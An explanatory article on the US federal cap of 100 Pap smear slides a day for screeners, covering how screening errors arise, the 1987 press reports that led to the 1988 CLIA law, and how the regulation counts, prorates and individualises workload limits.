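# Legal caps on screening workload, from Pap smear slides to human oversight of AI

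## Reading Pap tests, and what a throughput cap is

A throughput cap is a legal maximum on the number of items one person may review in a set period. Laboratories examine Pap test slides under a microscope for early signs of cervical cancer, and United States law allows one person to read no more than 100 of these slides in 24 hours. The limit is part of the rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which Congress passed after newspapers reported in 1987 that overworked laboratories were missing cancers. A few other kinds of inspection work have comparable limits. Organisations that ask people to review the output of AI systems now also face the practical question of how much one person can properly check.

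What a workload cap can achieve depends on how errors happen. Understanding errors in Pap tests requires knowing how a laboratory reads a slide and who, if anyone, looks at it again.

### From the clinic to the microscope

The Pap test looks for precancers, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's patient guide *Screening for Cervical Cancer* describes as cell changes on the cervix that might become cancer without appropriate treatment. Nearly all precancers start with an infection by the human papillomavirus (HPV). Most infections clear without treatment, but some lead to lesions, and a small share of the lesions become cancer. Macios and Nowakowski (2022), in *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening*, put the time from infection to invasive cancer at 10 to 12 years or more in the great majority of cases. During that time, screening lets a doctor find and remove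 a dangerous lesion in a woman who has no symptoms.

A clinician takes the sample by scraping cells from the cervix with a brush or spatula. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears* describes the original method, in which the clinician smears the cells straight onto a glass slide of about 25 by 50 millimetres. In the newer liquid-based method, the cells go into a vial of preservative, and the laboratory later spreads them on the slide in a thin layer, with less blood and fewer overlapping cells obscuring the view. StatPearls, a medical reference work, lists both methods as acceptable. In both, laboratory staff stain the cells so that their structure shows under the microscope.

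The National Cancer Institute explains that the same sample can also be tested for the virus itself. This HPV test is more sensitive than the Pap test and doesn't need anyone at a microscope. Some programmes now use it first and read a Pap slide only for women who test positive. CAP Today's *Impact of primary HPV testing on cytology lab statistical analysis* reports a survey with 2021 data in which only 9.6 percent of American laboratories said they were screening Pap slides from HPV-first testing.

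A cytotechnologist, a laboratory worker with specialised training that typically takes about a year, reads the slide. She moves it under the lens field by field, looking for cells whose appearance suggests a lesion. This first examination is called primary screening. She can report the slide as negative or unsatisfactory (if it has too few cells to judge, for instance), or pass it on as abnormal.

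Under the federal regulation in the eCFR, the laboratory's technical supervisor, a pathologist legally responsible for the work, must confirm every gynecologic slide that the cytotechnologist reads as abnormal or as showing only reactive changes, such as repair. The supervisor does not have to confirm ordinary negatives, but the laboratory must rescreen at least ten percent of negative cases before reporting them. The rest are reported on one person's reading.

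The proportions are lopsided because most women who come for screening have nothing wrong with them. Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, took 1,500 consecutive cases from a large commercial laboratory in the United States. The laboratory's final reports had called 1,402 of them negative, 87 abnormal and 11 unsatisfactory. When cytotechnologists reread the cases with the laboratory's usual equipment, they sent 153 to a pathologist and finished the other nine-tenths alone. (Some of the authors work for Hologic, which makes the equipment, though this hardly bears on how many women were healthy.)

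This division of labour saves pathologists a great deal of time. If a cytotechnologist flags a healthy slide, a pathologist will look at it and can correct the mistake. But if the cytotechnologist passes an abnormal slide as negative, in most cases nobody looks at it again.

### Sensitivity and false negatives

An abnormal item that the reviewer reports as normal is a false negative. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal items that the reviewer flags. Suppose a screener reads 1,000 slides, of which 50 are abnormal, and she misses 10 of the 50. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she never flags a healthy slide.

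| | Truly abnormal | Truly normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Reported negative | 10 | 950 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Her sensitivity is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent, so she misses one abnormal slide in five. But 950 of her 960 negative reports are right, which is 99 percent. A doctor who learned the true result for all 960 would think her very reliable. Because disease is rare in a screening population, a reader can miss much of it and still be right almost every time she reports a negative.

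The ten percent rescreen does little to expose the problem. A random tenth of her negatives is 96 slides, which will include, on average, one of her ten misses. The regulation also requires the sample to include women at higher risk, which should improve the odds somewhat. The second reader then has to spot what the first did not. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) cites an earlier trial in which the rescreen had a sensitivity of only 30 percent when the mildest category of abnormality was counted, and zero for anything more serious. At 30 percent sensitivity, the laboratory in the example would find an average of 0.3 missed slides in its sample. Multiplying by ten, it would conclude that the screener had missed three slides in all and that her sensitivity was 40 out of 43, or 93 percent.

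Real laboratories show a gap roughly like the one in the worked example. According to Renshaw and colleagues, most laboratories report sensitivities well above 95 percent based on rescreening, but large blinded studies, in which readers do not know how others read a slide, have consistently found a sensitivity of about 80 percent for routine Pap smears.

Laboratories in Canada and Britain use a better way to measure misses, which American laboratories do not use routinely. One screener skims each slide for about a minute and records an opinion, then a different screener reads it in full without knowing that opinion. The count of misses is corrected using the share of known abnormal slides that the quick look caught. If it caught only half of those found by the full reading, it presumably also caught only half of the abnormal slides the full reader missed, so the count of misses should double.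 Renshaw and colleagues applied this method to 51,792 smears at a Montreal hospital laboratory and found an overall sensitivity of 85 percent in the first eight months and 88 percent in the next eight. Individual screeners ranged from 64 to 100 percent. The extremes may be unreliable, because the screener with the fewest cases read only 281 slides, of which about nine would have been abnormal at that laboratory's rate of about 3 percent. Still, the spread suggests that a woman's chance of a correct result depends partly on which screener reads her slide.

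All these figures concern the reading of slides, which is only part of the sensitivity of the whole test. The test can also miss a lesion whose cells never reached the slide, because the brush missed it or because it lay deep in the cervical canal or under the surface. Macios and Nowakowski report that the sensitivity of the whole test ranges from about 30 to 87 percent across published studies. A limit on workload can only prevent reading errors, and the share of misses that are reading errors is uncertain. In one pooled analysis that they cite, reviewers reexamined 655 slides that had been reported as negative and found abnormal cells on 340 of them, or 52 percent. Several other reviews found a similar share, but in some, misreading accounted for only 5 to 15 percent of misses.

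The misread slides also tend to be hard ones. In another study that Macios and Nowakowski review, 34 of 43 false negative smears (79 percent) had fewer than 100 abnormal cells, compared with 5 of the 45 smears (11 percent) that screeners had correctly flagged. This may help explain why second readers do so badly.

### Why the errors stay hidden

A missed lesion has no immediate noticeable effect, and the woman still feels well after the test. If the lesion progresses, it usually takes years. Many lesions regress without treatment, so the error is never discovered. Others are found at the next routine test, where they may look new.

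She and her doctor can't check the result either. A negative report has the same wording whether the slide was read carefully or carelessly. The laboratory keeps the slide, and few of the doctors who order the test could interpret it. They can see how quickly the report arrives, however. Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart (2008), in *Informatics applied to cytology*, observe that doctors and patients very often take diagnostic accuracy for granted, and that turnaround time, the interval between the arrival of a specimen and the report, "unfortunately serves as the major 'quality' indicator" for both.

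Missed abnormalities eventually surface by two main routes. The first is the laboratory's own review. When a patient's current slide shows a high-grade lesion or cancer, federal regulations in the eCFR require the laboratory to review any negative slides it still holds for her from the previous five years. It has to tell her doctor about a significant discrepancy only if the finding will affect her current care, so she may never hear that an earlier slide was misread.

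The other route is to match screening records against a cancer registry, which requires a national programme and a long wait. Poland did this for about 2.36 million smears evaluated in 2010–2012. Within three years of their last smear, 1,460 of the women screened were diagnosed with invasive cancer, and *Risk factors of cervical cancer after a negative cytological diagnosis* reports that the last smear had come back normal for 399 of them (27.3 percent). Such a count cannot by itself separate misread slides from slides with no abnormal cells on them. Someone has to reread the slides, and a reader who knows that cancer followed will be inclined to see signs of it. To counter this bias, Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, mixed two other slides in with each suspect one and had three pathologists, each with 30 years of experience, read the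 whole set independently. The design is sound but expensive, and the results come long after the laboratory could have helped the women concerned.

### What a throughput cap limits

If nobody can observe the quality of a reading when it happens, a regulator may decide to control something that it can observe, such as the number of readings. This is what a throughput cap does. It is easy to confuse with other rules about work:

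- A production quota is a minimum that an employer demands, whereas a cap is a maximum that the law allows.
- A limit on working hours restricts how long someone works and leaves open how much she gets through in that time.
- A staffing ratio fixes the number of workers for a given amount of work, but one member of the team may still carry far more of it than another.
- A minimum time per item applies to each item separately, so that no single one can be rushed.

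A cap can become a quota if a manager treats the legal maximum as the normal day's work. The federal regulation explicitly forbids this, and laboratories repeat the warning to their staff. For example, the workload policy of UnityPoint Health Methodist, a hospital laboratory, describes the daily limits as maximums and rules out a quota of 100 slides.

A daily cap alone doesn't limit pace, since a screener could read 100 slides before lunch. The American limit therefore also bars anyone from reading the full 100 in less than an eight-hour workday, which works out to an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide. Pantanowitz and colleagues express the same limit as 12.5 slides an hour.

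The 4.8 minutes per slide is an average, so it does not guarantee enough time for any particular slide. A screener who spent two minutes on each of 90 easy slides and half an hour on each of 10 difficult ones would use exactly 480 minutes. That flexibility is probably desirable, given how much slides differ, but it also lets a screener comply with the cap and still rush a slide that needs more time. The average also assumes that she spends all eight hours examining slides. Time spent on paperwork or telephone calls reduces it, unless the limit falls along with the hours she actually spends at the microscope.

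Any cap of this kind rests on two assumptions. The first is that a screener who reads fewer slides will miss less disease, because she has longer for each slide and tires less. This is plausible for a task that involves searching a crowded slide for a few odd cells, but it could be wrong, or true only at extreme speeds. If most misreadings happen on slides where the abnormal cells are so scarce that a screener would overlook them at any pace, slowing her down will change little.

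The other assumption is that employers or screeners have reasons to hurry. Otherwise the cap would be harmless but have no effect, because people would settle at a sensible pace without it. A laboratory that earns the same fee for a slide however long the reading takes gains from quick readers, and a screener paid by the slide gains from reading quickly. Customers who judge laboratories by turnaround time add to the pressure, and a shortage of staff may too. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of people taking the profession's main proficiency test in gynecologic cytology fell by 38 percent between 2005 and 2022. Whether these pressures have actually led laboratories to read too fast depends on how they have paid their staff and priced their tests. Testing the assumption about the effect of haste instead requires measurements of how much disease screeners find at different workloads.

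## The Pap smear scandal of 1987 and the law of 1988

In 1987 Walt Bogdanich reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that some American laboratories were selling Pap tests at cut-rate prices and giving their screeners a reason to hurry. The reporting was part of a series on errors in medical testing. In his February article, he covered cholesterol screening in shopping malls as well as Pap smears, and complained that the government barely regulated laboratories. The article opened with the death from cancer of Janice Johnson, a 34-year-old mother of two. *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs* (Mahkorn, 1995) later quoted that passage as an example of sensational reporting.

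The article that did most to change the law appeared on the front page on 2 November, a date given in *The Papanicolaou Test for Cervical Cancer Detection* (1989). Its headline read in part "Cut-rate Pap mills process slides using screeners with incentive to rush". Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, credits that headline with opening the way to CLIA. Bogdanich won a Pulitzer Prize in 1988, and the citation calls his series "chilling" (The Pulitzer Prizes, 1988).

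One of the 1987 articles alleged that Pap tests failed to reveal cancer or abnormal cells 20 to 40 percent of the time, according to *Quality Assurance and Disciplinary Action for Independent Clinical Laboratories* (1989), a report by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Blinded studies find a miss rate of about 20 percent in routine reading, so that rate was not by itself evidence of haste. Showing that the "Pap mills" were to blame would have required comparing their miss rates with those of slower laboratories.

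### Reports of overwork

The evidence about workload came mostly from people in the trade. Cytopathologists and cytotechnologists told the Inspector General's staff that some screeners were reading 200 to 300 slides a day, when all their national organisations recommended 80. A television documentary shown in the Washington area in December 1987 said that screeners often had to read two to three times the recommended number, which would be 160 to 240 slides. In February 1989 the Los Angeles Times' *Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests* reported that the figure in some laboratories was four times the recommendation. Ann Moriarty, a cytopathologist whom Paxton interviewed, remembered quotas of more than 200.

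These figures agree fairly well, but they seem to be estimates and recollections rather than counts. They also describe the worst laboratories, so they are weak evidence of a typical screener's workload.

The Inspector General's informants explained how screeners came to read so many slides. Laboratories often paid by the case, which led some screeners to work a second shift at another laboratory. Others took slides home and read them unsupervised. The informants named seven main causes of error, including excessive workload, doctors who took poor samples, laboratories that accepted those samples, and weak rescreening.

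Low prices also gave laboratories a reason to spend as little labour as possible on each slide. The Los Angeles Times article *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* (1990) reported that laboratories had until recently used the Pap smear as a loss-leader. Some charged doctors as little as $1 a smear in return for orders for more expensive tests.

### California's limit of 75 slides

California already had a cap on workload, but it did not work. State law barred laboratories from asking a cytotechnologist to read more than 75 slides a day. Cytotechnologists could volunteer to read more, however, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* explained in May 1988, so laboratories paid them by the slide and let them do it. Donald York, president of the state's association of cytotechnologists, said it was "hard to say no" to the money.

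The sums were large for screeners. That month, part-time screeners at Cancer Screening Services, a North Hollywood laboratory that had processed 855,000 smears the year before, went on strike and won pay increases of 80 cents to $1 a slide. Even at 80 cents a slide, reading 50 extra slides a day would bring in $40, or nearly $10,000 over a working year, when full-time salaries in the state started at roughly $14,000 to $26,000. York, the only source for both figures, estimated that about 150 cytotechnologists in the Los Angeles area were working two jobs and averaging 150 to 250 slides a day across both jobs.

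The same article described the case of Loretta Embree, whose smears three Southern California laboratories had reported as normal over four years. A fourth laboratory found an abnormality, and she needed surgery to freeze the affected tissue. A pathologist who re-examined her old slides told her that three should have been reported as abnormal. She filed a complaint, which the state was still reviewing. Her case shows that misread slides can harm patients, but it isn't evidence that the screeners were rushing.

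A bill before the California Assembly would have limited each screener to 80 gynecologic slides a day and 19,000 a year. The yearly limit equals about 237 days at the daily maximum, so it would barely have restricted anyone with one ordinary job. The laboratory industry's spokesman called both limits arbitrary because they ignored individual ability. The California Medical Association's spokesman said the bill's supporters had not shown "major evidence" of a problem. A state Senate committee had already given in to industry pressure and removed the daily limit from a parallel bill. The industry accepted proficiency tests for screeners and a rule that screening take place only in licensed laboratories.

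Virginia Cardin, who ran Cancer Screening Services, thought a legal limit of 80 to 100 slides was reasonable but worried about its effect on slower workers. She asked why a laboratory would hire someone who could manage fewer than 80 if the law set that figure. She raised this problem of a cap turning into a quota before the federal limit existed.

Cardin also said that her laboratory, Cancer Screening Services, rescreened a tenth of its negative slides and found 5 to 6 percent of them misdiagnosed. That error rate is probably high. If a laboratory flags 6 of every 100 slides as abnormal and 5 percent of the other 94 are wrong, it misses nearly 5 abnormal slides for every 6 it catches. Some of the disagreements were presumably about trivial changes, so the true error rate may have been lower. The laboratory did at least check its own work, which not all of Cardin's rivals did.

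### The law before 1988

Federal law regulated laboratories in two ways, which the health department describes in the preamble to its rule in the Federal Register (1990). The Clinical Laboratories Improvement Act of 1967 applied to laboratories that tested specimens from other states. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older people and people on low incomes, set conditions for the laboratories they paid. A laboratory that took specimens only from its own state and billed neither programme was subject only to state law.

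State regulation of laboratories was often weak. The Inspector General found that about half the states licensed laboratories and that only a few ran comprehensive quality programmes. Only 10 percent reported any special oversight of Pap smears.

New York did the most. State officials carried ten smears by hand to each laboratory and tested every cytotechnologist individually. Between 1978 and 1984, only 10 of about 1,000 laboratories failed three times in a row, and only one of those failed a fourth test. The laboratories may have been very good, but the test couldn't measure a screener's accuracy on the two-hundredth slide of a normal day, because she read only ten slides, with an official standing by.

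Enforcement was weak even for the laboratories that federal law covered. The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA, now CMS), which ran Medicare, required states to inspect only 68 percent of laboratories each year because its budget had shrunk. From 1985 to 1987 it ended Medicare approval, wholly or for particular kinds of test, for 78 of the about 12,000 laboratories under federal regulation. Expulsion from Medicare was the main penalty available, and officials regarded it as a last resort. Three of the 37 laboratories they expelled in 1987 continued to receive Medicare payments.

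### The hearings and the statute

Congress held hearings in the spring and summer of 1988. The Inspector General, Richard Kusserow, testified and released a draft of his report. His recommendations included national standards for Pap testing and penalties short of expulsion that officials might actually use.

Patients also testified, including a woman who had cervical cancer, called by Senator Brock Adams of Washington. Seven years later, Mahkorn, an opponent of the law, wrote that an expert reviewer had found no laboratory error in her case during a malpractice suit that preceded her testimony. Either way, a single case could not show how common laboratory errors were. Kusserow's evidence about inspections and penalties was stronger because it came from a survey of all 50 state agencies and from HCFA's records.

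In August the health department proposed new laboratory rules under the existing statutes, including guidelines for Pap smears. Congress still passed a bill sponsored by Representative John Dingell of Michigan, and President Reagan signed it on 31 October 1988 (Moriarty, Fatheree and Laucirica, 2009, *Cytology PT*).

The new law required every laboratory that tests human specimens for medical purposes to hold a federal certificate, whether or not the specimens crossed a state line. For most kinds of testing, U.S. Congress' *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1988) left the detailed standards to the health department. For cytology, it listed eight things the standards had to include. The first was "the maximum number of cytology slides that any individual may screen" in 24 hours, though Congress did not set the number.

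Several items on the list match abuses that the press and the Inspector General had described:

- The maximum applies to "any individual", whereas California's limit applied to what a laboratory could ask for. A screener can't volunteer her way past it.
- It covers a 24-hour period rather than a shift, so a second job on the same day does not start a new allowance.
- All screening must take place on the premises of a certified laboratory, which ended reading at home. (This provision has become contentious again now that a screener can examine slides as images on a screen.)
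- Each laboratory must record how many slides each person screens in each 24-hour period and how many hours she spends doing it.

A laboratory's record covers only the slides a screener reads for that laboratory, so a screener could read a total of 160 slides a day for two employers while each held a lawful log.

The rest of the list addresses other causes of error by requiring criteria for rescreening, proficiency tests under normal working conditions as far as practicable, procedures for rejecting badly prepared slides, retention of old slides, and periodic inspection by people who understand cytology. The statute also let regulators impose a penalty between a warning and expulsion, a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation or each day of substantial noncompliance.

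The list does not cover pay or prices, so laboratories could still pay by the slide and sell the test below cost. Congress ordered a limit on how many slides a person could screen but left the incentive to hurry in place.

### Inspections before the new rules

The government began acting against suspect laboratories before the new standards were in place. By February 1989 more than 15 were under inspection nationwide. One of them, Central Pathology in the Los Angeles suburb of Tarzana, was about to lose its payments for cancer tests from Medicare and Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme. Federal inspectors had reviewed a random sample of 1,258 of its Pap smears. They alleged that the laboratory had misdiagnosed as many as 12 percent and had missed conditions ranging from herpes to advanced cervical cancer, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989), which gave the industry average as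 about 5 percent. The laboratory rejected the findings.

Central Pathology also said that its screeners averaged 81 slides a day, very close to what the professional organisations recommended. If both the laboratory and the inspectors were right, something other than volume caused the errors, and a limit of 100 slides would have changed little. But screeners could have read far more than the average on some days, and a laboratory under investigation has an obvious reason to give a low figure.

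A year later, inspectors reviewed 331 cases at the company National Cancer and judged 64 of them, or 19 percent, inaccurate or misleading. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the inspectors considered the smears in a tenth of the cases totally unsatisfactory for evaluation. A screener in a hurry might well let a poor smear through. A company might also do so to avoid annoying its customers by asking for another sample, and a cap on slides does not prevent that.

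### Where the number 100 came from

The health department had to set the workload limit. It published its first cytology standards in March 1990, before most of the other rules under the new law, because Congress had emphasized Pap testing so strongly. The rule was final, but the department invited comments until 14 May. On 21 May it proposed wider laboratory standards, which drew thousands of comments. According to CDC's *Regulations for Implementing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992), the department then modified the cytology standards in response to public comments and practical experience. The final version, dated 28 February 1992, set the maximum at 100 slides in 24 hours.

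Several other numbers had been in circulation. The table converts each into the average time per slide if a screener read for a full eight hours.

| Slides a day | Where the figure came from | Minutes per slide |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | California's limit on what a laboratory could ask for | 6.4 |
| 80 | Recommendation of the national cytology organisations; California Assembly bill | 6.0 |
| 80–100 | Cardin's view of a reasonable legal limit | 4.8–6.0 |
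| 100 | Federal rule of 1992 | 4.8 |
| 200–300 | Heaviest workloads described to the Inspector General | 1.6–2.4 |

Some of the people reading 200 or 300 slides must have worked much longer than eight hours, so they had more time per slide than the last row suggests, but they were presumably also more tired.

The federal limit is half the lowest figure in that row, so it clearly prohibited what the mills were accused of doing, but it is a quarter above the number the profession recommended. A shortage of screeners may help explain the choice, though this is a guess at the regulators' reasoning. About 20 percent of cytotechnologist positions in California were vacant in 1988, and only nine students in the state were training for the work. A national limit of 80 could have left more slides than screeners were allowed to read. California later settled on 80, and Paxton notes that laboratories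 handling slides from the state must observe the lower figure.

The limit does not seem to have come from an experiment. Alberto Gutierrez, an FDA official, told a federal advisory committee that it was "based on expert consensus opinion" (Gutierrez, 2016, *Cytology Workload Issues*). Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that the original numbers "were just decided upon without any scientific backing".

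The two descriptions are compatible. Experienced cytologists can probably tell that 250 slides a day is too many, and a regulator who wants to stop that does not need to know whether the ideal figure is 80 or 100. But consensus does not show how much more disease screeners would miss at 100 slides than at 80. Anyone setting the limit on principle would need that estimate, and would then have to decide how many missed lesions justify the cost of more screeners.

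### The case against the law

Mahkorn, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made the critics' case most fully. She called the press coverage naive and sometimes sensational, and quoted an official of the American Association of Clinical Chemists who described the resulting law as "legislation by anecdote". She pointed out that Congress had ordered five studies of the law's relevance and impact, including one on the harm inaccurate results did to patients. None had begun when the department issued its final rules in 1992.

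The complaint about evidence is fair, and it applies to the slide limit as well as to the rest of the law. But most of Mahkorn's argument concerns the small laboratories in doctors' offices, which now had to meet federal standards for simple tests such as throat cultures. HCFA estimated that the law would add $1.2 to $2.1 billion a year in costs. Very little of this can have come from limiting how many Pap slides a screener reads, and someone could agree with Mahkorn about throat cultures and still support the slide limit.

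Her other main objection was that the government could already have closed any of the Pap mills under the 1967 act. The action against Central Pathology partly supports this, since officials took it before they had written any standards under the new law, but they acted only after two years of bad publicity. The 1967 act also did not cover a mill that took specimens only from its own state. If such a mill billed Medicare or Medicaid, officials could stop those payments, but they did so under the separate conditions of those programmes.

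*A Woman's Worry*, a March 1993 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the American Society of Cytology, the College of American Pathologists and the American Society of Clinical Pathologists all opposed the law. Cytologists argued that no society had accredited any of the mills responsible for the false readings, and that the government should just require such laboratories to seek accreditation. The statute went partway towards this by letting a laboratory obtain its certificate through a private accrediting body, provided that the body's standards are at least as strict as the federal ones.

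The objection about price is harder to dismiss. *Reason* reported that the average cost of a Pap test in New York had risen from $10 to $30 after the state adopted similar rules in 1988, and that Planned Parenthood thought the federal rules could push the price to $50 nationwide. Marshall Austin, a cytopathologist in South Carolina, warned that women on low incomes would buy groceries instead. A representative of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists had said in 1988 that most women who died of cervical cancer had not been having yearly smears. If more careful reading makes the test more expensive and fewer women take it, the law could lead to more deaths. A simulation published in 1992, *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988*, examined this dispute.

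The price figures need some care, because the *Los Angeles Times* already gave $20 to $50 as the typical cost of a Pap smear in 1990, before the federal limit of 100 took effect. Some very cheap tests may have been possible only because the laboratory rushed the reading or made its money on other tests. A rise from that level is partly the cost of doing the work properly. Some women can't afford the new price, but a subsidy would help them more than a cheap test that misses their cancer.

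Austin came to approve of the slide limit. In 2005, as president of the American Society of Cytopathology, he was still criticising the law's proficiency tests as a political solution rather than a scientific one. But he told CAP Today (*Past now present with cytology PT*, 2005) that limits on slide volume were "probably the most significant quality improvement" in the cytology rules, because some laboratories clearly had been pushing people to read too many. Moriarty had doubts about where the number came from, but she also thought workload limits had improved quality far more than proficiency testing had.

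## What the 100-slide rule says

The slide limit that Austin and Moriarty praised is in one paragraph of the federal cytology regulation, section 493.1274(d) of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The government's online edition, the eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, gives the text as of 14 August 2026. Under that paragraph, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in a 24-hour period, however skilled they are. The laboratory's technical supervisor also sets an individual limit for each screener, based on that person's measured performance, and this limit may be lower than 100.

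### One hundred slides, wherever she reads them

The limit applies to slides rather than patients, and it covers Pap slides and slides from other parts of the body combined. The regulation describes 100 as an absolute maximum that a laboratory must not use as anyone's performance target. The limit applies "irrespective of the site or laboratory", so a screener who reads 60 slides at a hospital in the morning may read at most 40 at a commercial laboratory that evening.

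The 1988 statute made each laboratory record the slides its screeners read, which left a gap for screeners with two jobs. The regulation tries to close that gap by requiring the laboratory's records to cover each person's slides and hours at every employer. Because a laboratory can't observe work done elsewhere, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* requires each cytotechnologist to document the slides they examine for any other employer.

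Some states add their own reporting duties. The Illinois Administrative Code's *Section 450.1155 Cytology* requires a screener to leave a signed copy of her work log every week at each laboratory where she works. Under the New York Public Health Law's *Clinical laboratories and cytotechnologists examining Pap smears* (2024), she must tell each laboratory about any work she has already done that day. All of these rules depend on her honesty, and a screener who wants the extra pay has a reason to underreport her work.

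### Prorating by the hour

The full 100 slides require at least an eight-hour workday. If a screener spends less time than that examining slides, the laboratory has to reduce her maximum in proportion, which is called prorating:

maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

The 100-slide limit is prorated by screening hours for part-time staff and for full-time staff with other duties. Someone who spends four hours at the microscope and four hours preparing specimens may read up to 4 × 100 ÷ 8 = 50 slides. The maximum remains 100 even for someone who screens for ten hours, although the formula would give 125.

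Even a laboratory that reads one slide a year could break the limit, according to Robert Bredt, who directed a public laboratory in Texas and inspected others for the College of American Pathologists. He told Paxton that several small laboratories had argued they could not break it because they never read even 100 slides in a month.

To be allowed a single slide, a screener must spend at least 4.8 minutes examining it (8 ÷ 100 = 0.08 hours). If she finishes in four minutes, the formula allows her only 0.83 of a slide, and she has exceeded her maximum. In a busy laboratory, she could make up for a quick reading by spending longer on other slides, but when she has only one, the average becomes a minimum time for that slide. The regulators probably didn't have this case in mind, but it follows from the formula.

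Prorating matters more for ordinary full-time screeners, because few of them can spend all eight hours of a shift looking at slides. Moriarty estimated that a cytotechnologist working a full day might screen for 6.5 or 7 hours at most. The formula would then allow 81 or 87 slides, close to the 80 that the professional organisations recommended in the 1980s. If the laboratory instead counted her whole shift as screening time, she could read 100 slides at about four minutes each. The New York State Department of Health's guidance, *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), explicitly excludes breaks and other duties from the calculation.

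Moriarty said she did not think anyone had really studied the prorating method. It allows the same pace in the first hour as in the eighth, which is sensible if misses come mainly from haste. But if they come mainly from tiredness, someone on a two-hour shift could presumably screen somewhat faster than 12.5 slides an hour without missing more. The formula would then be too strict for her and perhaps too lenient for someone at the end of a long day.

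### Half slides and exempt slides

Cytology laboratories also examine nongynecologic specimens, such as fluid from around the lungs or cells drawn from the thyroid through a needle. The laboratory may count one of these slides as half a slide if it was prepared with a liquid-based method and the cells cover no more than half of the available area. A screener could therefore read 200 such slides in a full day, or 80 of them and 60 Pap slides.

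Bredt explained the reasoning to Paxton: these preparations often contain few cells and are relatively easy to screen. The concession does not extend to Pap slides. When someone screens a Pap slide entirely by eye, it counts as one, even if a liquid-based method has confined the cells to a small part of the glass. (Different counting rules apply when software selects the areas to examine.)

Area is only a rough guide to how much work a slide takes. Moriarty complained that CLIA had "dumped everything in one bucket". In her experience, cytotechnologists at large laboratories commonly screened thyroid and other needle samples faster than Pap tests because the process is different. Unless those samples qualify as half slides, each counts as much toward the limit as a Pap slide, on which a few abnormal cells may be hidden among thousands.

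The limit also covers pathologists when they are the first to examine a slide. A technical supervisor who does primary screening can exclude tissue slides, such as biopsies, and previously examined cytology slides from her 100. So she can confirm her cytotechnologists' abnormal findings without those slides counting toward her limit. Bredt noted that pathologists must still keep workload records when they rescreen negatives or review a patient's old slides.

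This exemption is reasonable if the main danger is that the only person to examine a slide will miss an abnormality, since an already examined slide has had its first reading. It is harder to justify if the limit is meant to prevent fatigue. A pathologist who has spent six hours on biopsies is probably tired when she turns to new Pap slides, but none of the biopsies count toward her limit.

Cytotechnologists have no such exemption, so the slides they rescreen count against their 100. New York proposed to state this explicitly in its own standards (New York State Department of Health, *Comments and Responses*, 2020). If ten screeners each read 100 slides a day and report 90 as negative, rescreening ten percent of the negatives adds 90 slides, most of an eleventh person's daily maximum.

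### Each screener's own limit

The technical supervisor must set an individual workload limit for everyone who does primary screening, reassess it at least every six months, and adjust it when necessary. In Bredt's example, the supervisor might lower the limit from 100 slides to 80 for a cytotechnologist who has difficulty working at a high rate. The cytotechnologist must then follow the new limit as strictly as the legal maximum.

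The regulation specifies two kinds of evidence for a screener's workload limit. The first is a rescreen of ten percent of the slides she read as negative, which a technical supervisor, a cytology general supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist must carry out. The laboratory documents every result, and the technical supervisor uses the screener's record when setting her limit.

The second compares the screener's interpretations with the supervisor's. For Pap tests, this covers only the slides she passed on as abnormal or reactive, so it can reveal false alarms and wrongly graded lesions but not the abnormalities she missed. It is more informative for nongynecologic work, because a technical supervisor has to review all of those slides, including those the screener thought were normal.

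The laboratory must also compare each person's case reviews with its overall statistics and document the reasons for any discrepancy. But the regulation has no formula for converting an error rate into a slide limit. The supervisor has to decide whether a screener who makes slightly more errors than her colleagues should read 90 slides, or 70, or attend a training course and continue at 100.

Supervisors seem to lower the limit very rarely. Bredt, an inspector, estimated in 2010 that 95 to 99 percent of cytotechnologists had theirs set at the maximum. That was an impression rather than a count, and practice may have changed since. If the estimate is roughly right, the individual limit has little effect on most screeners.

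Perhaps nearly all of these screeners can read 100 slides accurately, or perhaps there is too little evidence to tell the accurate ones from the inaccurate ones. Suppose a screener misses one abnormal slide in five at a laboratory where 5 percent of slides are abnormal. If she reads 80 slides a day for 120 working days between reviews, she reads 9,600 in total. The rescreen covers about 920 of the slides she called negative, about ten of which are abnormal. A second reader with a sensitivity of 30 percent, as in the trial that Renshaw and colleagues cited, would find about three of those ten.

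Suppose a colleague reads the same number of slides but misses only one abnormal slide in ten. The rescreen will find between one and two of her errors on average. If errors turn up at random, there is about a one in three chance that the rescreen will find no more errors by the worse screener than by the better one over those six months. Selecting more slides from high-risk women should make the two easier to tell apart, but it is hard to estimate by how much. A supervisor who sees three errors against one or two does not have strong grounds for cutting anyone's allowance, particularly when the cut also reduces how many slides the laboratory can process.

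Even an accurate error rate would not show whether a lower limit would help. A screener who has never learned to recognise a certain kind of abnormal cell may miss it just as often at 60 slides a day as at 100. To set the limit well, the supervisor would need to know how the screener's accuracy changes with workload, but the regulation does not require anyone to measure that.

The pathologists and directors who set individual limits also disagree about the 100-slide maximum. Bredt said that some thought 100 was too many for anybody, while others thought the number was arbitrary and believed that some screeners did better at higher rates because they got into a rhythm. Supervisors who think 100 is too many can set lower limits, but no individual limit may exceed 100.

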